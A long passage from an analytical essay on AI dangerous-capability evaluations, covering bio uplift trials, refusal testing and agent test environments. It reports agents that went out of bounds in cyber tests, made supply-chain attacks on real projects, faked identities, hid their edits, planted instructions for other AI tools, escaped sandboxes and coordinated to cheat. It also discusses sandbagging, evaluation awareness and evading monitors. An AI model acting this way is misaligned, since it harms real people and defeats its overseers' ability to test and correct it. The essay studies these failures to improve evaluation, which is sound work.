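*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) went on to make the right DNA, which made manual skill look like the obstacle. However, many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those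 (41%) succeeded. The 29 may have been the more able participants, so the others might have done worse than 41% even with good advice.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. The trial is therefore poor evidence about the models now on sale, and it does not show that the next group of novices would also fail.

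Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, think biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, since people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. But the DNA and virus tasks proved harder than expected. Experts had misjudged which steps stop people, and a bottleneck assessment depends on that judgment.

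### Trials on a computer and on paper

Trials done entirely on a computer have found larger effects. Zhang and colleagues gave written biology tests to 10 people from non-scientific backgrounds and programming-based tasks to 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half.

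On the virology test, novices with models scored 27.7% and experts scored 22.2%. The models often did better without the novices. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while people using models scored 25.3%. Uplift also depends on what people without a model have to work with. The only test on which models didn't help was a long virology task for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper.

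The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virus experiment (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The Institute also tested some plans in a laboratory to check its scoring. This is good evidence about writing plans, but as CSIS points out, it doesn't show that the non-experts could have carried them out. A smaller trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), gave novices laboratory work but had too few participants for a significant result. Researchers have begun similar trials in other fields, such as RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which had 157 participants.

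The largest of these trials, run by Amazon, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 people with limited training write attack plans for assigned scenarios. Some had only the internet, some used an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model, then used it to revise the plan the next day. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

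Before the trial, the researchers defined material uplift as a statistically significant improvement in some rating, by at least 10% of its range, both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard, although experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the biological plans and 69% of the chemical ones.

Gupta and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each would have to be significant at the 0.25% level. This reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real effect, and Vaccaro and colleagues advise against relying on it in safety research, where a miss is more serious. The three negative results are therefore less reassuring than the trial's size suggests.

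Amazon then trained the model against the radiological uses and updated its content filter, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested. The model may still have the ability, though, which would matter if someone bypassed these protections.

### No attacks to check the score against

The experts in Amazon's trial estimated the percentage chance that a plan would succeed in delivering a weapon or causing mass casualties. A weather forecaster can check how often it rains after forecasting a 20% chance of rain, but nobody may carry out these plans, so nobody can find out whether those rated at 20% would work 20% of the time or 2%. Gupta and colleagues call this an irreducible property of such research.

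The thresholds for these ratings come from how often known past attempts led to an attack. This is better than picking an arbitrary number, but it doesn't correct for errors in the experts' ratings. If the experts rate every plan ten times too high, even a hopeless plan can exceed an accurate threshold.

Comparing two groups of plans avoids some of this problem, because an expert who is too generous to both will still get the difference roughly right. The comparison doesn't help if the experts are more generous to one group. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with a model were longer and more often set out in steps, which could make a plan look more thorough without making it more likely to work.

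Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking proxy tasks against one another. Researchers would describe many tasks along the same dimensions, calculate how similar any two are, and test whether performance on one predicts performance on another. They suggest that a proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks that weren't used to fit the prediction. This could weed out bad proxies. If a knowledge test can't predict who will succeed at harmless laboratory work, there is little reason to trust it to predict success at weapons work. A proxy that passes still has to be extrapolated to the dangerous task, just as a braking model fitted to gentle stops has to be extrapolated to an emergency stop.

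### Lower and upper bounds

A model that completes a task can do it, but when a model fails, the tester may just have prompted it badly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one.

Their main example shows how much test results depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain kind. Other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts, a gap nobody could have inferred from the original result.

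Barnett and Thiergart concede that a developer worried about human misuse only needs to know the most that attackers could get out of a model, not the most it could ever do. If the developer's testers are better than the attackers at drawing out a dangerous ability and still fail, the attackers will probably fail too. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse and the ability to train it further, but they lose these if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it. Barnett and Thiergart also think that current tests very probably overlook important threats or fail to bring out the models' full abilities.

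The Frontier Model Forum offers a partial answer: match the elicitation effort to what the relevant attackers could achieve, leave a margin for better techniques, and treat results as valid for a limited time. This gives a developer an upper bound that applies only to people with particular skills and tools, as of a particular date. The margin has to be substantial, since the UK AI Security Institute raised one model's score on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by spending two weeks improving its tools and instructions.

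Uplift trials can't provide even this restricted bound if their participants use the models badly. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. An average also doesn't show how unusual people perform, and a trial may not include any. If one novice in 100 were unusually good at getting expert help from a model, a group of 77 would have a 46% chance of including no such person.

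### Whether warning signs come first

Developers also hope for some warning from precursor abilities, lesser skills that a model should acquire before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that nothing guarantees this order. The gap between the two abilities may be so short that both appear between one round of tests and the next. They may also appear together if they have a common cause, such as a new technique that improves both.

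Barnett and Thiergart accept that a developer who is surprised by a finished model's abilities can still guard against misuse by testing the model thoroughly and deciding not to release it. This protection depends on the tests finding the dangerous ability and on nobody stealing the model.

In biology, the expected order has roughly held so far, though this is only one sequence in one field. According to the UK AI Security Institute, models overtook experts at written laboratory troubleshooting in mid-2024, began producing feasible experimental plans in late 2024, and overtook experts at troubleshooting from images in mid-2025. The models of mid-2025 still made no clear difference to how many novices finished the laboratory work. Because models now have all these written skills, developers can no longer use the appearance of those skills as a warning and need to find later signs.

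### Checking that the test works

When a hospital laboratory tests blood for a virus, it also runs a sample known to contain the virus. If this positive control comes back negative, something is wrong with the test, and the patients' negative results can't be trusted.

An uplift trial could include a third group, coached by an experienced biologist, as a positive control. If the coached novices finished the tasks no more often than those with only the internet, the tasks would be too hard or the trial too short to detect any kind of help. We would then learn little about the models from finding that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues had no such group, so the best available substitute is their calculation of how large an effect their trial could have detected.

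The natural positive control for a knowledge test is a group of people who certainly have the skill. Working virologists scored about 22% on the virology test, so a developer can't treat a model's score of 20% as proof that it lacks practical ability.

A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether they could detect this by telling models to underperform. With small models, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity worked well, while monitors that see only what the model writes became less accurate as the tasks got harder. On a larger model doing a more complex task, both kinds of detector lost accuracy, perhaps partly because deliberate failures are hard to tell from genuine mistakes. Models trained to imitate weaker ones were harder to catch than models simply told to underperform.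 The Institute had found no model sandbagging unprompted in its test runs, but given these results, its detectors could have missed one.

### Paired requests for testing refusals

A developer can test a model's refusals without causing harm by asking dangerous questions and deleting the answers. The hard part is choosing the questions. Suppose she collects 100 dangerous questions about viruses and 100 harmless ones about cooking. A filter that blocks every message containing the word "virus" gets all 200 right, but it would also block a nurse asking about the flu virus.

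Paired requests prevent this mistake. The two requests in a pair have the same subject and nearly the same wording, and differ only in the harmful element. One might ask how to open the lock on the user's own shed after losing the key, and the other how to open the lock on a neighbour's shed while he is away. A filter that reacts to the word "lock" will treat them alike. Each pair has four possible outcomes:

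| Harmless request | Harmful request | What the result indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | Refused | The limit falls between the two |
| Refused | Refused | The limit is too tight |
| Answered | Answered | The limit is too loose |
| Refused | Answered | The model is reacting to something other than the harm |

The developer needs to count each outcome separately. Suppose one model separates 70 pairs out of 100 correctly, refuses both requests in 25 and answers both in 5. Another also separates 70, but refuses both in 5 and answers both in 25. The second model refuses fewer harmless requests but answers five times as many harmful ones. To locate the limit more exactly, the developer can write a series of requests that become more harmful in small steps and see where the refusals begin.

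The test shows only whether the limit matches the judgement of whoever decided which request in each pair is harmful. Users can also lie about whose shed it is, and a vaccine laboratory and an attacker may send the same words. A filter that uses only the text cannot distinguish them, so the developer has to find out who is asking.

Determined users also disguise their requests. The UK AI Security Institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, though for biological misuse the effort required rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. A developer can test for disguises by applying the same one to a harmful request and its harmless counterpart. If the model answers the disguised harmful request, its limit is too loose. If the developer then strengthens the filter and it refuses both disguised requests, she may have taught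 it to block the disguise rather than the harm.

Results like these can be hard to interpret without pairs of harmless and harmful questions. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants who used models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, and they conclude that the safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use. But the participants were answering biology test questions, and a well-placed limit might allow many of those. To tell whether the safeguards were too loose, the researchers would have needed a clearly harmful counterpart to each question.

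## Test environments for AI agents and how they fail

A tester can delete a dangerous answer before anyone reads it. But if an AI agent with access to tools breaks into a real company's database during a test, the harm has already happened by the time the tester reads the log. Evaluators therefore give the agent a made-up company to break into. The agent can then carry out the forbidden action instead of a proxy task. It can find a genuine weakness, break in and take the data without harming anyone, because the data are invented and the company has no customers.

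### Made-up networks, offices and websites

Evaluators test hacking skills in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The usual exercise is capture-the-flag, in which the agent must retrieve a protected piece of data called the flag. A correct flag normally shows that the agent got through the defences, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability.

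Simulated offices test how an agent behaves when nobody has asked it to attack anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated workplaces with applications for email, messaging, project management and sales. OpenAI used ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions to invite mistakes, but left a safe way to finish every task. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as leaking data or spending money without permission, 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.4% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%.

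A simulated website can be as simple as a message board stored on the agent's own machine. OpenAI filled one with posts urging the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts in 52% of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the posts.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to do some of the work.

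Capture-the-flag measures an agent's capabilities, while the offices mostly measure how it will behave, which AISI considers significantly harder to find out. A tester can establish that an agent is able to attack by telling it to. To learn whether it would attack unprompted, she has to give it an opportunity, and the agent has to respond as it would in a real situation.

### Why evaluators wanted real connections

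Real attackers use the internet to download tools, read manuals and research their targets. An agent in a sealed network may fail only because it lacks a program that any attacker could quickly download, and the evaluator will then underestimate the model. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a statement from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because without it the scenarios stop resembling the attacks they are meant to measure.

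Realism also matters in the offices. An agent that finds no email older than yesterday has good reason to think that nobody works there.

The simplest way to give a test environment a realistic internet is to connect it to the real one. But the agent can then reach real people, so the test is harmless only if the agent leaves them alone, and the evaluators don't yet know whether it will.

### 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

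In late July 2026, AISI used a capture-the-flag exercise to compare a new cyber range with an older one. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a capable attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which would have blocked the abilities it wanted to measure. Both choices were common among evaluators, though the public can't use the models in this form.

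On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines. The evaluators investigated and found that the agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

The agent, which ran on Claude Mythos 5, tried to solve its exercise with a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them to run malicious code, and tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI tools might pick them up.

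These attempts failed. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected some code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. A few had a limited effect outside the test, but AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
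| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 21% of its runs. The other five models never did so in 44 runs, but this is weak evidence that they stay within it, because by the rule of three their average rate could still be as high as about 7%.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol took one of its two unsanctioned actions using credentials that another developer's agent had left in public. Sol's count might have been lower if AISI had tested it alone.

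AISI gives several causes. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't be solved within the rules. The mistake doesn't explain every case, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The task listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and put several systems off limits, but it gave no rules for using the open internet. AISI had not thought such rules were clearly necessary for models trained to behave well.

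The agents used a connection that AISI had given them and did not break out of its sandbox, the sealed-off part of its computers where the tests ran. AISI had accepted the risk of this connection with earlier, weaker models and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. It also says that in several cases the agent failed only because the people involved were vigilant.

### Incidents at OpenAI, Irregular and Anthropic

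According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. The models got into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the test.

According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI had a warning weeks earlier, when it accidentally gave impossible tasks to models in training. The models used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat, which OpenAI noticed only when it caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the immediate weakness and resumed training, but within days the agents had rebuilt the channel they had used to coordinate. Seemingly impossible tasks also contributed to what happened at AISI, so checking that a test has a permitted solution matters for safety as well as fair scoring.

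The instructions for Irregular's exercise described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left the environment connected. Irregular had also given the fictional target company a name that happened to match a real website. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real site, extracted credentials and got into a live database.

Irregular says this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen logs would have less than a 10% chance of seeing a case. Automatic monitoring is also difficult because the agents are supposed to attack something, so existing tools flag most of their legitimate actions.

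Anthropic's models were among those Irregular had tested. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported three incidents, which Anthropic had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed its models could have had internet access. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

That search left out some tests because Anthropic didn't know they were connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company found these tests in August, along with a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others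 as serious. This wider search is much better evidence than the first because it didn't depend on Anthropic knowing which environments were sealed.

### What closing the connection costs

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI had made the promised changes by 1 October and could resume most of its evaluations. Staff now have to justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default. A new system monitors runs in real time and can block out-of-bounds actions. AISI also reconsidered how it designs the tests and their environments, and it had promised extra checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

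Evaluators have mainly changed what they assume about the agent. AISI (2026) now holds that an environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. A barrier certificate has to meet the same standard for disturbances.

In August, OpenAI said it would review when a test has to stop and how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes moving the training and evaluation of its own frontier models into offline environments.

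An offline environment contains only the tools and websites that its builders thought to include. If an agent fails because it needed something else, its failure is not evidence that an attacker with full internet access would fail. This makes it harder to show that a model is unable to do something, which is what matters when a developer decides that a model is below a capability threshold. Evaluators could estimate the error by running harmless tasks with and without an internet connection, though the missing tools may matter more for hacking than for those tasks.

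AISI is trying to keep some of the realism with fine-grained controls, which can limit an agent to certain parts of the internet. Another option is to simulate the internet with a second language model, so that the agent can, for example, write to a software maintainer who doesn't exist. Nothing the agent does then reaches anyone, but the second model may invent a reply that no real maintainer would send. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real settings and, after these containment failures, should not try to.

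### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

The flaws in an artificial environment also give the agent clues. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform to see what the agent could find out. AISI reports that, despite the initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

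The most direct way to measure evaluation awareness is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and count how often it mentions being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this for Astra before its release. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that the model voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples with reasoning effort (how much a model reasons before answering) set high, and in 50.6% with it set to maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the same high setting. Apollo used GPT-5.5 for comparison because it couldn't read the chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor.

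How often a model voices awareness of being tested depends heavily on the test. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model, Astra voiced such awareness in 9.6% of the replays and Sol in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original records of the employees' work, which came from several models. The original work was real, so in most of those cases the model had presumably mistaken it for a test.

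Counting what a model writes misses any suspicion it doesn't write down. This problem is growing. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose, the model could sometimes do so without alerting monitors built to detect deliberate underperformance.

Evaluators can ask a model to tell real records from simulated ones, as OpenAI did with replayed conversations, instead of relying on models to say when they suspect a test. On the coding tasks, the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook Astra's replay for the real record 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. This measures how convincing the environment is, but a model that can spot a simulation when asked may not be thinking about it while it works.

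### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

A model may notice that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. OpenAI therefore keeps a separate count of what it calls oversight gaming, in which the model reasons about how it is being graded or monitored and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. A second model reads the chain of thought and identifies these cases. OpenAI warns that this judgement doesn't establish causation. The second model can check that the reasoning about oversight came before the action, but not what the first model would have done without it.

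A proper experiment would change only the model's belief about whether the situation is real. That is difficult, because any detail that makes a situation look real may also change how tempting or harmful the action is.

In a simpler check on the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI counted flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking. Across all the tasks, Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73, so Astra had 53% fewer. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had said it suspected a test, Astra had about 57% fewer. If Astra had improved only by behaving well whenever it voiced suspicion, the gap should have shrunk. Unvoiced suspicion could still account for some of the gap.

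After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and studied the model's actions and reasoning. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

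This suggests that the stated belief doesn't control the behaviour. If a model attacks whether or not it says the victims are real, "they are only simulated" may be a justification rather than its reason for attacking.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated version of the incident

AISI also based a new test on the July incident and ran it on Astra. The agent faces a hard cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts have failed and internet access appears to be on by accident. Language models simulate every tool the agent uses, so it cannot reach any real network or person.

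Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits. It wrote malicious code for outside projects, invented identities to deceive developers, and made legitimate contributions first to win their trust. AISI then made a small change to the wording to rule out the internet more explicitly, and the count fell to 2 of 500. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%, or 13 in every 1,000 runs.

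AISI examined some of the runs that were more likely to go wrong, and in all of them Astra's reasoning considered what was in scope. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), including in cases where its reasoning had recognised them as automated.

These results look worse than OpenAI's own. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym and planted a tempting target outside the permitted one. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. Yet AISI found that Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in its simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had. Both tests offer the agent a forbidden shortcut on a very hard problem, but the models rank differently on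 them. A developer who ran only one of the tests would draw too broad a conclusion about which model respects limits.

### Reading good and bad results

A test can miss a danger if the model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. A model may also behave badly in the real world because it thinks it is in a test. This mistake seems to partly explain the July incident, though AISI could not establish how far the agent understood that it was acting on real people. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent's reasoning included the line "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". GitHub is the website that hosts the project it attacked. The agent still appears to have concluded that the project's developers were part of the exercise.

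When a model suspects that it is being tested, good results are weakened more than bad ones. In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra voiced suspicion so often and the testing period lasted only three days. OpenAI suggests treating such results like those of an exam whose questions the model had already seen in training.

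Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 1,000 runs but voices suspicion of a test in 411 of them. Discarding those leaves 589 clean runs, and the rule of three still puts the rate of misbehaviour below about 0.5%, a tolerable loss of precision compared with 0.3% for the full thousand. But if the model silently suspected a test in most of the remaining runs and believed only 50 of the 1,000 were real, the bound is about 6%, and the tester can't know that she should use it. Those 50 runs may also be unrepresentative, since the most tempting opportunities to misbehave tend to look the most like tests.

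The same doubt applies to comparisons between models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation.

Some people would also discount bad results. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that no real people are involved, its 60 attacks are much weaker evidence that it would attack real people. Irregular doesn't believe its own incident reveals anything notable about any particular model, because the real site lacked several common security practices, which made it easy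 for most frontier models to exploit.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend the opposite, that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their argument is stronger. In July, Mythos 5 thought its targets were simulated, but its reasons were wrong and real people were involved. If a model attacks whenever it can persuade itself that the victims are imaginary, it is more dangerous the more easily it can do so. Models also have plenty of reason to expect a simulation, because developers train and test them in simulations all the time.

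Bad results therefore deserve more weight than good ones, much as completing a task proves an ability while failing it may only reflect poor elicitation. Some comparisons are also fairly informative even if the model suspects a test. AISI gave Astra two sets of instructions in the same simulated world, so it is hard to explain the whole fall from 60 attacks to 2 by saying that the model recognized the simulation. Astra could still have taken the explicit ban as a sign that somebody was checking whether it would obey.

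Evaluators can test the charitable reading of Astra's attacks by correcting the inaccuracies Astra pointed out, rerunning the exercise and checking whether Astra attacks less often as the simulation becomes more convincing. AISI is running follow-up experiments on how much Astra's belief that it is in a simulation affects its behavior.

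## Setting a limit when its location cannot be confirmed

A developer who can estimate where harm begins but cannot confirm it can enforce a limit some distance inside the estimate. This distance is the safety margin. Its best width depends on how uncertain the estimate is and on how bad it is to set the limit too loosely compared with too strictly.

### How wide the margin should be

Suppose an engineer estimates that an old bridge can carry 100 tonnes. Her uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 tonnes, so she sees about a two-in-three chance that the true capacity is between 90 and 110. She has to post a weight limit w. A limit that is too tight costs c for each tonne it falls below the true capacity, because lorries have to take a detour, and a limit that is too loose costs 999c for each tonne it exceeds that capacity.

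To find the best limit, she considers raising w slightly. Let F be the probability that the bridge can't carry w. For each tonne she adds, she saves c with probability 1 − F and loses 999c with probability F. She should go on raising w until the two balance:

999c × F = c × (1 − F), so F = 1/1,000.

The best limit is the 0.1% quantile, the weight that she thinks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too much for the bridge. On a bell curve with an average of 100 tonnes and a standard deviation of 10 tonnes, this is 3.09 standard deviations below the average, or about 69 tonnes. If the standard deviation is 20 tonnes, the limit drops to about 38 tonnes.

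The exact cost ratio has only a modest effect on the limit. With a standard deviation of 10, a ratio ten times larger lowers the limit from 69 tonnes to 63, and one ten times smaller raises it to 77. An engineer who wants to let more lorries across will usually gain more by inspecting the bridge than by arguing about what a collapse would cost.

All these figures assume that the bell curve is accurate far from its centre, where she has no data. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the bridge has a hidden crack and can carry only about 50 tonnes, again with a standard deviation of 10. This hardly changes the average, but it lowers the best limit from 69 tonnes to about 37. Records of similar bridges may not reveal the problem. Even if engineers had loaded 50 of them until they broke, there would be a 61% chance that none had a crack.

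The average and standard deviation of a bridge's capacity don't even determine whether it should be open. A bridge that has a 1 in 101 chance of being unable to carry any load, and otherwise carries 101 tonnes, has the same average of 100 tonnes and standard deviation of 10, but the best limit for it is zero.

### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Unlike the engineer, an AI developer has no scale like tonnes on which to set a margin of 3.09 standard deviations. Anthropic instead built the margin into the burden of proof. Its policy required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

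Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company handled this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had judged the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards, so it applied them while continuing to investigate.

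Anthropic also noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Uncertainty is therefore greatest near the threshold, where the decision is hardest, which is a reason to start being cautious early.

The precaution imposed a fairly small burden. The new classifiers were meant to block only a narrow range of material about biological weapons. The new security measures included a cap on how fast data could leave the computers that held the model, which gives Anthropic time to notice a thief copying the model. It makes sense to risk a reversible mistake to avoid an irreversible one. Anthropic could remove the protections later if it found that Opus 4 didn't need them, but it couldn't have recovered a stolen model.

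According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was similarly unsure at first whether GPT-6 Astra reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After more tests, it concluded in September 2026 that the model did. This means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

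Developers also use margins for refusals. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attempts to get round its cybersecurity safeguards while it worked on reducing the classifiers' false alarms. Such a margin can later shrink, as it did for Fable 5's biology classifier. Anthropic attributes the drop in blocked questions to a classifier that had become better at telling harmless requests from ones that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. If that is right, Anthropic could block fewer questions without accepting more risk, which resembles inspecting the bridge and raising its limit from 38 tonnes to 69.

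### The higher weapons threshold

The Opus 5.5 system card says Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 abilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 abilities, which concern new ones. Opus 5.5's results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had judged to disqualify Mythos 5.1 from CB-2.

In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. Participants worked with the model for up to 16 hours on one of two research scenarios, one of them about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared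 with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were.

Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but wants to know what number would have changed it. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and he is not convinced this method will catch such a step change in advance.

His doubt seems justified. Comparing each model with the last works well if abilities grow gradually, but a model might already have most of the necessary knowledge and be held back mainly by poor judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing. A new technique that improved its judgement could suddenly make it much more dangerous, and users might discover that technique after the model's release.

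*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay from June 2026, argues that verdicts on whether a model has crossed CB-2 are biased towards "not crossed", even when everyone is acting in good faith. A developer can conclude that a model hasn't crossed it by pointing to one missing or uncertain step, but concluding that it has requires evidence that comes close to someone developing a weapon, which nobody is allowed to collect.

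The essay proposes adding warning levels below the threshold, tied to things a developer can measure, such as how long a task takes. For example, a company might promise extra protections once a model saves experts ten working days on a test project. The rise from 8.4 days to 15 would then have triggered those protections. The company would still have to use its judgement to choose ten days, but it would do so before seeing the result.

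### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company was still working on a framework for full safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star" because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, making them harder to complete than a safety case for an aircraft. OpenAI's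 *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards that such a case could draw on, including sealed-off environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against misuse once the public uses it.

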